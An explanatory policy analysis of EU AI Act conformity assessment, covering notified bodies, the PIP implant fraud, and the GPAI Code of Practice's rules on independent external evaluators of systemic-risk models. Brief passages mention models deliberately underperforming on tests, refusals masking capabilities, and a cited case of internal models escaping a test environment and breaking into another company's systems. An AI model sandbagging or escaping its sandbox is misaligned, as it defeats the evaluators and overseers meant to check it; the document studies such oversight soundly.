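If the standards are still unfinished in December 2027 and the Commission has not adopted common specifications, every provider that puts a new biometric system on the market will need a notified body. Once the standards are ready, a provider that follows them in full can do without one. Certifiers thus have to hire scarce specialists for work that may largely disappear a few years later, which could make some reluctant to apply to become notified bodies.

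Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If a system is both part of a regulated product and listed in Annex III, its assessment again follows the product law's procedure.

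A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for a product, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that a self-learning system makes after release do not count as substantial if the provider planned for them and described them in the original documentation.

### Choosing a body, and limits on shopping around

A provider that needs an assessment of a biometric system may choose any notified body in the EU that is designated for that type of system. A Spanish company can choose a Dutch body because it is cheaper, faster, or has a reputation for being less strict.

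The provider cannot choose its notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, will use the system. The market surveillance authority for that area acts as the notified body instead. For national police, this is usually the data protection authority, and for EU institutions it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. These authorities don't depend on the provider for future business, but they have a different conflict of interest. An authority that has approved a face-recognition system may later have to investigate it, and finding a serious fault could mean admitting that it missed the fault when it approved the system. The rule applies only if the system needs an outside assessment. A provider that has fully applied the standards can still assess the system itself, even for a police customer.

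Annex VII, which sets out the outside assessment, has one rule that stops providers from sending the same system to several notified bodies and choosing the most favorable verdict. The provider must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. The amended Article 43(3) now extends this requirement to the assessment of the quality-management system behind AI in regulated products.

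Article 45 adds another limit by requiring a notified body that refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate to inform the other notified bodies. It has to report approvals only on request. Bodies that assess the same types of system must also share relevant information on negative results. A provider that fails in Germany can still apply in Italy, and may have good reason to if it has fixed the problem or thinks the first body was wrong. But the Italian body will know about the refusal and would find it hard to explain later why it had ignored it. A provider can also appeal a refusal through the procedure that Article 44 requires.

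A provider can avoid a recorded refusal by withdrawing its application when the assessment starts to go badly. Article 45 does not expressly require the notified body to report a withdrawn application, although the broader duty to share negative results might cover faults it has already found. The Medical Device Regulation expressly requires a notified body to tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws before a decision, and requires the manufacturer to disclose earlier withdrawals and refusals when it applies elsewhere. The AI Act could easily have copied these rules.

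None of these limits applies before the provider submits an application. A provider can ask several bodies about their prices, schedules and general approach, then choose the one that seems most accommodating. Some of this is ordinary and useful competition, but it also gives every body a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness, even with the duty to report refusals. A shortage of bodies may reduce this pressure, because a body with a year-long queue can afford to lose a client.

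### Systems built on a provider's own model

The Omnibus stops some of the largest AI companies from choosing their own notified body. For example, a developer might build an emotion-recognition tool on its own general-purpose model and have to obtain an outside assessment. The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment, and the developer applies to the Commission. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. If the body does the work badly, the Commission can end the arrangement immediately.

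A start-up that builds the same tool on a model licensed from an unrelated company chooses its own notified body, unless the tool becomes part of a very large online platform or search engine, in which case the Commission's procedure applies. The procedure does not cover AI in regulated products if its only connection to the AI Office is that one company developed both the system and the model. A medical-device maker that builds diagnostic software on its own model therefore still chooses its own notified body.

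Under the Commission's procedure, the developer still pays the notified body directly for the services the Commission has entrusted to it, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The payment matters less because the Commission decides who gets the next assignment of this kind. A notified body that wants more of these assignments has to satisfy the Commission, though it may also hope to win the developer's other certification work. Article 75 does not specify how the Commission should select a body or whether it must check the body's existing business with the developer. It also doesn't address systems for police use, which Article 43 assigns to the market surveillance authority for assessment.

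The procedure shows that the EU can have providers pay for assessments without letting them choose the assessor, so it needs no public money for the assessments. But it covers few systems, because few high-risk uses require an outside assessment.

### The PIP breast-implant fraud

Medical devices provide the best-known test of this design, because manufacturers have chosen and paid their notified bodies since the 1990s. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that went to several hundred thousand women worldwide. For years, it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after reports of unusually many ruptures. In 2013, a court in Marseille convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud and sentenced him to four years in prison.

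PIP's notified body was the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. According to the facts recorded by the EU Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. The notice gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In February 2017, the Court held in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. It also held that notified bodies are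 there to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient can claim damages from one.

French courts disagreed about how this applied to TÜV Rheinland. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the certifier in 2015. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that judgment in October 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which in May 2021 found the certifier negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained throughout that PIP deceived it.

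The case is weak evidence against letting companies pay their own certifiers, although it is often used to argue against the practice. The litigation concerned what TÜV Rheinland failed to check, and the courts did not have to decide whether its fees had influenced it. A certifier with no financial tie to PIP would probably have missed the gel too if it had announced its visits and never opened the accounts. The case shows most clearly that a determined fraudster can deceive an auditor who looks only at what the company presents. Fees may still have mattered, though that is hard to prove. The law let the certifier decide whether to arrive unannounced, and a certifier that wants to keep a client has a reason to announce its visits.

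A 2012 newspaper investigation provides better evidence on independence. Reporters from the BMJ and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as a Chinese manufacturer seeking approval for an invented metal hip implant, whose design resembled one already withdrawn for safety reasons. Some of the notified bodies they approached appeared willing to certify it. The reporters had supplied documents that pointed to the danger, so these bodies could not claim it had been hidden from them. The investigation covered too few bodies to show how common this willingness was, but it does show that a manufacturer looking for a lenient certifier could expect to find one.

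### What changed for medical devices

The Commission responded in 2013 with a recommendation and a regulation. The recommendation called on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test samples, and compare the amount of raw material a manufacturer buys with the number of products it makes. That comparison could have exposed PIP. Under the regulation, experts from the Commission and other member states joined each country's assessments of its own notified bodies, which it had previously carried out alone.

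The number of medical-device bodies fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60 over the next few years. Some lost their designation or had it restricted, while others merged or decided that staying in the business was no longer worth the cost. The fall suggests that some national authorities had been too generous to their own firms. It doesn't show how many of these bodies had a problem with independence, because the joint assessments also covered competence and procedures.

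The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made joint assessment permanent and required every notified body to apply again. Only about twenty had a new designation when the regulation began to apply in May 2021. In 2023 legislators gave manufacturers several more years to move their older products to the new rules, partly because there were too few notified bodies to certify them. The stricter checks probably improved the bodies that remained, but they also caused years of delay for patients and manufacturers.

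The AI Act keeps only part of this system. Annex VII requires periodic audits of a provider's quality-management system and lets the notified body run extra tests on certified systems, but it does not require unannounced visits, whereas the Medical Device Regulation requires at least one every five years. For software, an unannounced inspection of the premises may be less useful than an unannounced test of the product. A biometric provider could do as PIP did and submit one version of its model for certification but sell another. A notified body could detect this by buying the product as an ordinary customer and comparing it with the certified version, but Annex VII does not require it to do so.

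The Act has no joint assessments of notified bodies either. A certifier of medical devices that uses the single application may still undergo one, because the medical device rules already require it. A firm that wants to certify only face recognition or emotion recognition will normally be assessed by its own country's authority, and other countries will then have two weeks to object.

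## How the Code defines an independent external evaluator

External evaluators of systemic-risk models must meet a definition in the glossary of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The developer that wants to engage them is the first to judge whether they do. They do not need approval from a national authority, whereas a firm must be examined by one before it can work as a notified body.

### The glossary entry

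*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer that signed the Code. Dependence on one of that developer's subsidiaries or associates also disqualifies an evaluator. The evaluator must also be "otherwise free from the Signatory's control" in reaching conclusions or making recommendations, including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies. The definition covers evaluators who test a model before release, those who get access afterwards, and outside reviewers of a developer's cybersecurity.

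Dependence is a matter of degree, although the word "no" makes the first half of the definition sound absolute. A firm can sell a developer one week of testing without depending on it, and the definition doesn't set the point at which a larger contract would make the firm dependent. It also has no blanket exclusion for evaluators with a financial tie to the developer, and no cap on how much they may have received from it.

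The Code itself creates some ties between developers and outside evaluators, so those ties must be acceptable. Its appendix on model evaluations requires developers to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, including computing budgets and engineering support. Evaluators can also reach an unreleased model only through its developer. If all these ties counted as dependence, no evaluator could qualify as independent, so the definition must concern ties that go beyond what the evaluation needs.

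An evaluator could depend on a developer financially through fees, grants, free computing credits or shares. It might depend on the developer operationally if it borrows the developer's staff or has built its main testing tool on the developer's model. Management dependence is the easiest kind to recognise. It exists if the developer can appoint the evaluator's director, and probably also if one of the developer's executives chairs the evaluator's board.

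The glossary does not define "associates". In accounting, an associate is a company over which an investor has significant influence, and international standards presume such influence from 20% of the votes. If a cloud company owns a quarter of a developer, the developer is the cloud company's associate, but not the other way round. An evaluator that depended on the cloud company's grants could therefore test the developer's models and still meet the definition, even though the cloud company would profit from a successful release. The entry also omits parent companies and founders, so a non-profit evaluator could meet the definition while depending on personal donations from a developer's chief executive. In everyday English, "associates" could include most of these people and companies. That reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but a developer could reasonably say it had relied on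 the accounting meaning.

The second half of the entry, on control, resembles the ISO definition that certifiers use. The Code's version is stricter than it looks, because the glossary defines whatever follows the word "including" as a minimum. An evaluator that lacks either contractual safeguards or a conflict-of-interest policy therefore fails the definition, even if it doesn't need the developer's money. The entry does not specify what the contract must contain, but sensible terms would stop the developer from editing the conclusions or making the fee depend on them.

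The Code's definition has no look-back period. A researcher who left the developer's safety team on Friday could evaluate its models as an independent evaluator on Monday if she has no other ties to the company. By contrast, the test for experts appointed by the Commission covers the previous 12 months.

The Code's definition also does not mention rival developers, whereas Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider's competitors. An evaluator that earned all its income from Google could still count as independent of OpenAI. It would have an incentive to judge OpenAI's model too harshly, which is less dangerous for the public than leniency but no more accurate. It would also see an unreleased product made by its client's competitor. The Code requires evaluators to protect commercially confidential information, but this would not make the evaluator's judgement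 any fairer.

The definition also leaves open whether an employer's dependence on a developer counts as the evaluator's own. It applies to "a natural or legal person", so a developer can engage a professor in her own name even if it finances half of her department. She may personally receive nothing from the developer, even though her colleagues' jobs depend on its grants.

Under one of the chapter's recitals, signatories accept that its commitments must serve the goal of assessing and reducing systemic risk. This gives limited guidance on how strictly to read the definition, because both a strict and a lenient reading can be defended as serving that goal. A strict reading makes a favorable result more believable. But if it disqualifies most of the few organisations able to run the tests, a developer that finds no evaluator may release its model without one. This is the best argument for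 a lenient reading, and its strength depends on how many competent evaluators there are.

### Four invented evaluators

Suppose a non-profit with a yearly budget of €2 million studies whether models deceive their users. A developer gives it credits worth €300,000 a year at list price, which the non-profit uses for nearly all its experiments. The developer now asks it to test a new model before release.

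On a strict reading, the non-profit is financially and operationally dependent, because the developer can end the gift at any time and most of the research would end with it. On a lenient reading, it is not, because it cannot pay salaries with credits and could run similar experiments on other companies' models, some of which are free to download. Credits that the developer supplies only for the evaluation are acceptable on either reading, since the Code requires developers to provide adequate computing resources. For other credits, the fairest test seems to be whether the non-profit could continue without them. An organisation that has built five years of work around one company's model might not survive losing that company's credits, while one with credits from four developers could probably continue after losing one of them.

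The second evaluator is a testing firm that earns 35% of its income from one developer. When its managers review a draft report, they know that losing that client would mean dismissing staff. A strict reading of the definition excludes the firm, because "no" dependence should rule out partial dependence too. On a lenient reading, the firm does not depend on any single client, because it would shrink but survive on the other 65% of its income.

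Under EU law, an audit firm that has received more than 15% of its total fees from one listed company or bank in each of three consecutive years must disclose this to the client's audit committee and discuss the threat to its independence. By that standard, an evaluator that gets 35% of its income from one developer plainly has a problem. But auditors have thousands of potential clients, while only a few companies build systemic-risk models. An evaluator with five developers as its only customers, each paying the same amount, would get 20% of its income from each and exceed the auditors' threshold with all five. A workable limit for AI evaluators would probably have to be higher than 15%, or allow firms some years to find other customers. Even then, a firm at 35% would be hard to accept unless it had a long contract that the developer could not cancel over an unwelcome result.

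Suppose a consultancy helped write the developer's Safety and Security Framework, which describes, among other things, the capability levels at which the developer must add safeguards. That work ended eight months ago and brought in little of the consultancy's income, and the developer now hires it to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The consultancy barely depends on the developer, so to disqualify it, a strict reader has to rely on the requirement for "suitable" conflict-of-interest policies and argue that no suitable policy would let a firm test a model against limits it had helped to choose.

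The lenient reading is stronger here because testing whether a model can break into a computer network is different from judging the quality of the Framework, and the consultancy no longer needs the developer's business. That reading is less convincing if the consultancy also recommended the safeguards it is now testing, because a bad result would reflect on its own advice. A notified body in a comparable position could not make this argument, because Article 31(5) bans it from consultancy.

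Finally, a researcher left the developer last year under an agreement that still gives her company shares in instalments over the next two years. She now works alone and wants to evaluate the company's next model. On the strict reading she fails, because part of her future income depends on the company's value, and perhaps on its goodwill if the agreement lets it cancel the shares. On the lenient reading she passes if the shares are a small part of her wealth and the company cannot take them back, because she then has a financial interest in the company but doesn't depend on it.

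That distinction follows the glossary's wording but leads to an odd result. Once the shares vest, the developer loses its hold over her, which weakens the case that she is dependent, although she still has just as much to lose from a finding that delays a release. The AI Office applied a broader idea of independence when it chose the people who wrote the Code. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) explains that they were selected partly for their independence, including "absence of financial interests". If the glossary had included those words, it would have excluded the researcher. If she worked for a larger evaluator, the definition would apply to the organisation, which could probably solve the problem by keeping her off the project.

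A developer that took the lenient view each time could appoint all four.

### The first two drafts

The AI Act gave the Code's drafters little guidance. Under recital 114, developers should test systemic-risk models "through internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The first draft of the Code, of November 2024, went further by requiring developers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", a passage reproduced in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The draft named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers and referred to AI Office guidance, where available, for the details. It did not define independence. Instead, the drafters asked readers what would make a third-party evaluator appropriate and how the Code should allow for the immaturity of the industry.

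The drafters received 354 responses to that draft. According to their notes in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024, some respondents wanted stricter requirements and others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Developers argued that the field was too young for a mandate and that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which no model could go on sale until an outsider had approved it. Other respondents insisted on mandatory testing before release. Both sides asked for much more detail on who would count as an adequate assessor.

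The second draft was a compromise. Developers would have had to use "qualified external assessors" only if they could not show that a model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if they lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk themselves. Developers could also reject an assessor's conclusions as long as they recorded the disagreement. These changes largely addressed the fear of pre-approval, because an assessor's objection could not block a release.

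The draft also contained the first real test of independence. An assessor needed "sufficient levels of independence from the provider", with contractual provisions to ensure impartial results and with appropriate policies on conflicts of interest. The other three qualifications were knowledge of the risk, technical skill and information security. Assessors recognised by the AI Office did not have to meet these qualifications separately, and the drafters expected the Office to publish a list of such assessors. Government bodies could qualify, and the drafters deliberately did not require assessors to be based in the EU.

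"Sufficient" is a vague standard, but the list would have made it somewhat clearer. Developers could have seen which organisations the AI Office accepted and inferred what share of income or kind of past employment it tolerated.

### The argument over the third draft

The second draft drew 336 responses, and the third followed on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the drafters had considerably diluted the Code's safeguards since the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to "self-exclude" from independent external assessment. The trade association techUK (2025) told its members that companies releasing systemic-risk models would need independent outside experts to evaluate those models.

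*AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that some industry groups called the external risk assessments "burdensome". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that a duty to use outside evaluators would go beyond the Act because recital 114 allows internal testing. It adds that few outside experts can assess these risks and that nobody has yet established criteria for trusting their results.

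The submission proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment rather than require it, and only when a model posed additional risks, the developer lacked expertise, and a qualified assessor was available. The second draft would have required outside assessment if either of the first two conditions was met. The submission also opposed fixed qualifications for evaluators, arguing that norms set before there was better evidence could exclude people with useful but unusual backgrounds.

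That is a fair objection to requiring a doctorate but a weaker one to independence rules, because one doesn't need a mature science of AI evaluation to know that a tester may go easy on a company that provides most of its income. The legal objection is stronger, since the recital presents internal and external testing as alternatives and the Code's drafters could not add duties to the Act. But the Code is voluntary, so a developer that disliked outside testing was free not to sign.

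Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued the opposite in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, published by the think tank Interface. They wanted outside assessment to be the default, with an exemption only for developers that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. In their view, people who test AI models have so much discretion over method that a company testing its own model is both designing the test and judging the result. They answered the complaint that evaluators were scarce by saying that a firm requirement would give new ones a reason to enter the market. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators for competence, independence and organisational integrity.

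They cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence against relying on internal checks. Boeing is a reasonable example, because the US aviation regulator had let the company's own employees do much of the certification work on its aircraft. But Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, Arthur Andersen and EY, who approved their accounts for years, so those scandals are better evidence for accreditation and strict independence rules than for outside assessment as such.

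This debate was far more about whether to require outside evaluators than about how independent they should be, which may be one reason the final definition is so short. Soder and Oueslati named independence as something to accredit but did not propose a threshold for fees or shareholdings. The industry submission did not discuss fees or shareholdings either.

### What the final text changed

The Code of July 2025 requires outside evaluation unless one of two exemptions applies. One exemption resembles Soder and Oueslati's proposal because it gives a public call open for 20 business days (four weeks) as an example of an adequate search. The Code does not include their accreditation scheme. The table compares the final rules on independence with those of the second draft.

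| | December 2024 draft | July 2025 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Sufficient" independence from the developer | No financial, operational or management dependence, and freedom from control |
| Where it appears | Among the assessor's qualifications | In the glossary; the qualifications cover expertise, security and confidentiality |
| What the developer explains in its Model Report | Its choice of assessor, judged on all the qualifications including independence | Its choice of evaluator, judged on qualifications that do not include independence |
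| Recognition by the AI Office | Possible, and it removes the need for an explanation | Not mentioned |
| Express protection from retaliation | For assessors before and after release | For evaluators given access after release |
| Outsiders' task before release | Relevant parts of the risk assessment | Model evaluations |

The wording of the standard became stricter when "no dependence" replaced "sufficient independence", but the AI Office may learn less about whether evaluators meet it. Independence is no longer one of the qualifications, so a developer can explain its choice in the Model Report by describing the evaluator's expertise, security and confidentiality agreement, without mentioning who funds it. An evaluator who isn't independent doesn't count under the Code, so a developer that presents one as "independent external" is vouching for its independence. The AI Office can't verify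 this from the developer's statement alone, and would have to ask for the contract or the evaluator's accounts.

The change to the rule on retaliation also weakens independence. Under the second draft, developers promised not to punish assessors who tested models before release, for instance by restricting their access to models. Under the final Code, developers expressly promise this only to evaluators with access after release. For an organisation whose research depends on early access, losing it could hurt as much as losing a fee. A threat to cut off access is arguably a form of control, which the definition forbids, but an evaluator would find that hard to prove if the developer just stopped inviting it to test models.

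Outside evaluators have a narrower task in the final Code than in the second draft, which makes some conflicts of interest less serious. Under the second draft, an outsider might have assessed whether a risk was acceptable, and the drafters also encouraged developers to have outsiders review their Frameworks. A consultancy that had helped write a Framework would have been a poor choice for either job. The final Code requires outsiders only to conduct model evaluations, and the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

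### The AI Office's 2026 workshop

The AI Office began gathering evaluators before the Code was finished. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations attended a workshop the office held in December 2024, which became the starting point for its Network of Evaluators. The network includes research institutions, companies and public bodies. Participants in that workshop or another in April 2025 joined by giving their consent, so membership does not show that the AI Office has examined an organisation's finances. The network is also separate from the list of recognised assessors that the Code's second draft promised.

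On 12 June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators should have when developers engage them under the Code. The workshop was tentatively set for 15 July, less than three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and was meant to inform "the development of robust requirements". This wording implies that the requirements still had to be developed eleven months after the Code's publication. The call excluded the scientific panel and the experts whom the Commission appoints because the Act has separate rules for them.

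Applicants had nine days to respond. The Office would select them for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models, their published work on AI governance, or both. Such people are the most likely to know how evaluation contracts work and where developers apply pressure, but many of them would also have to meet any resulting requirements. An evaluator that earns a third of its income from one developer is unlikely to propose a 20% limit, and an academic with no commercial clients might set the limit so low that few firms could meet it.

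As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have published any outcome from the workshop or later guidance on these evaluators' independence, so developers and evaluators still have only the glossary entry to guide them.

The AI Office could clarify many of the terms already in the definition through guidance, without changing the Code. Samwald and colleagues included a recital under which signatories accept that the chapter must be read in accordance with the Office's guidance on the Act. Amending the Code would be slower because signatories would have to sign the updates, according to the preamble to the third draft. In guidance, the Office could state what share of income normally amounts to dependence, which free credits count, and whether "associates" includes parent companies and large shareholders.

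Past employment and money from rivals are harder to cover this way, because the entry refers only to present dependence on the signatory. The Office could still argue that a conflict-of-interest policy is "suitable" only if it covers them. A signatory might object that this turns a brief reference to policies into a new set of prohibitions. That objection would be reasonable against an outright ban, but much weaker against a duty to disclose such ties, which is a normal part of a conflict-of-interest policy.

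The AI Office sent developers its first requests for information in August, apparently before it had published its own view of the Code's definition. The companies that received them had to account for evaluators they had already chosen under that definition.

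## How developers appoint evaluators before releasing a model

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out the rules on outside testing before release in less than a page. It makes the developer responsible for every step, from looking for evaluators and checking that they are independent and qualified to agreeing terms with them and giving them access to the model. The AI Office normally learns about these choices from the Model Report, which may not arrive until the day of release.

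### The duty to use outside evaluators

Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, outside evaluations are "in addition to internal model evaluations", so a developer can't contract out all its testing. The Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators unless one of two exemptions applies. Developers' own safety policies are less strict. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for it "when available and feasible".

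The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so a test of a model's hacking ability does not satisfy the duty for biological weapons. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also assess any others it identifies for its model.

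Outside evaluators take part in the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before putting a model on the market. The developer must repeat the assessment if new facts undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and generally every six months for its most capable models. It can reuse earlier tests that are still suitable, so a repeat assessment won't always need outside evaluators.

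A company that uses a new model only internally can probably wait to appoint evaluators, because the full assessment isn't due until the model's release. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders should examine internal use too. One of their reasons is that internal models at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Models that are similarly safe or safer

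A developer does not need outside evaluators for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer can then avoid repeating expensive tests on, for example, a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model.

Under Appendix 2, a reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or its developer must have completed the full assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report. The Office does not have to agree with the report. The company making the comparison must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Few companies know a rival's unpublished model that well, so most will use one of their own.

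The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially.

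The developer applies this test itself, with a safety margin for uncertainty. It must justify the result in the Model Report, but it does not need anyone's approval before releasing the model.

The exemption for older reference models is generous because it applies even if no outside evaluator has ever tested them. A statement by the chapter's chairs, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of July 2025. OpenAI could therefore still use o3 as a reference for a small new model. That seems tolerable, since more than a year of public use has given OpenAI a good deal of evidence about o3's risks.

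A series of small improvements could be a bigger problem. If each new model is slightly more capable than the last, by an amount its developer considers immaterial, the fifth could be much more capable than the first without any outsider having tested it. The Code doesn't explicitly forbid this. However, Appendix 2 describes the skipped evaluations as parts of the full assessment, which suggests that a model released without them hasn't completed the assessment and cannot become a reference model. The AI Office could adopt that reading in guidance.

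If a reference model loses its status, for example because a serious incident shows that its risks were unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The exemption will rarely apply to a company's flagship models for risks such as cyberattacks, where each generation tends to score higher than the last.

### When a search for evaluators fails

A developer can also go without outside evaluation if it fails to appoint qualified independent evaluators despite searching early and promptly notifying those it identifies. The Code doesn't define "early". It gives a public call open for 20 business days only as an example of a search, so a developer could instead write to a dozen organisations it knows.

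A developer might find a suitable evaluator but fail to appoint it because they can't agree on pay, confidentiality or the right to publish. A developer that wanted to avoid outside testing could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept, and then report that its search had failed. It would struggle to defend this, because Appendix 3.5 also requires it to give evaluators adequate access, time and resources. But the AI Office would have to see the offer to know that it was inadequate.

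A failed search for an outside evaluator does not delay the release, but the developer must take the additional uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code requires a safety margin for weaknesses in testing, and the lack of an outside test is a reason to widen it, by an amount the developer chooses. A wider margin changes nothing for a model far below the level its developer considers dangerous, but if the model is just below that level, the developer might have to add safeguards or give access only to vetted customers.

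### Qualifications and resources

An evaluator must meet three qualification criteria:

- It has significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models.
- It has appropriate information security.
- It has agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

Appendix 3.4 applies to both the developer's own teams and outside evaluators. Its examples of suitable expertise include having a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, and having worked in the field for three years. Equivalent experience also counts, so a self-taught hacker with a good record could qualify.

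The developer must then provide the following:

| Resource | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Access | As appropriate, the model's activations and gradients (numbers that help show how it works internally), its raw output scores, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | As appropriate, the model's standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results |
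| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests; 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods |
| Other resources | A computing budget for long, parallel and repeated runs, adequate staffing, and engineering support |

The version with the fewest safeguards matters because a model's refusals can hide its capabilities. A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and an attacker who gets around the refusals can use that ability.

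The access an evaluator needs depends on the test. An evaluator can study persuasion by talking to the model, but may need to examine its internal activity to find out whether it is deliberately underperforming. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that developers typically let outsiders send queries and read the answers, but not examine the model's internals. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that earlier research found query-only access insufficient for many rigorous audits.

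*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission, objected that giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, computing budgets and engineering support on request would go far beyond existing norms. The final Code still requires the budgets and support, but only "adequate" access. Developers can also take security into account, and must run background checks on contractors who might get access to a model's unreleased parameters.

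The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's test runs without express permission. If it could see the questions, it could train the model to do well on them. It could also spot a bad result early and dispute it before the evaluator had finished. The evaluator usually can't see what happens on the developer's servers, so it has to rely on the contract and the developer's technical settings.

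### What the developer decides

Appendix 3.5 thus leaves most of the important decisions to the developer:

- Who does the testing. There is no approved list, and the developer can go straight to a firm it has used before.
- How many evaluators take part. The Code uses the plural but sets no number.
- Which risks they test. The developer identifies any risks beyond the four that every signatory must assess, and decides for which risks its model is similarly safe.
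- The contract and the pay. The Code prescribes no standard terms or fee, and no right for these evaluators to publish.
- How much access, information and time is adequate, and when testing starts.
- How much weight the findings get in the decision to release.

The scope set in the contract can determine what an evaluator finds. If a developer hires a firm only to test whether a model can write malware, the firm may never discover that the model is good at tricking employees into revealing passwords. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a narrow scope lets a company formally meet its commitments while critical risks go unexamined. It also reports that most such contracts are confidential and individually negotiated, so outsiders can't tell how narrow the scope was.

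A developer cannot ignore the findings, because it must consider the results of its risk analysis when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. But the evaluator cannot block a release. Measure 1.1 requires the developer's Safety and Security Framework to describe how governments and other outsiders influence its release decisions, but explicitly excludes the results of independent evaluations from this requirement. The developer therefore doesn't have to commit in advance to, for example, delaying a release if the model scores above a certain level on an outside test, and only has to explain afterwards what it did.

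### What the Model Report must contain

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to describe in the Model Report how it decided to proceed, including whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision.

Measure 7.3 requires the developer to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and to describe the access and resources that internal teams and outside evaluators received. That description is probably the most useful part for judging an outside test. If the internal team had ten weeks with an unrestricted version and the outsiders had six days with the public one, the AI Office should be able to see the difference. The developer can instead arrange for the evaluators to send their part of this information directly to the Office, which is better because the Office then doesn't have to rely on the developer's account.

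The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer may not store an evaluator's test runs without permission, so it presumably has to get that permission or ask the evaluator to supply the samples.

Measure 7.4 requires the developer to attach any available evaluators' reports, though the evaluators keep control over publication. The Code doesn't require an evaluator to write a report, so a developer could arrange to hear the findings in a meeting. It would still have to include the relevant results under Measure 7.3, but in its own words.

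Measure 7.4 also requires the developer to explain its choice of evaluator "based on the qualification criteria". Those criteria don't include independence, so the explanation doesn't have to mention who funds the evaluator. A developer that used no outside evaluator must instead justify relying on one of the exemptions.

Developers must normally give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must cover how the evaluators' input informed the decision to release, but it need not explain why the developer chose them.

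### An example of one release

In this hypothetical example, a developer plans to release a model on 7 April 2027. Early in January, it compares the model with its own reference model. The new model is similarly safe on manipulation and on biological and other weapons, partly because the developer removed much of the relevant science from the training data. It scores higher on hacking and on working without supervision, so the developer needs outside evaluators to assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control.

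| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer opens a public call for evaluators |
| 5 February | The call closes after 20 business days |
| 12 February | The developer notifies the evaluators it has chosen, then completes contracts and background checks |
| 22 February | Testing begins |
| 19 March | Testing ends after 20 business days |
| 24 March | The evaluators deliver their reports |
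| 7 April | The developer releases the model and gives the AI Office its Model Report |

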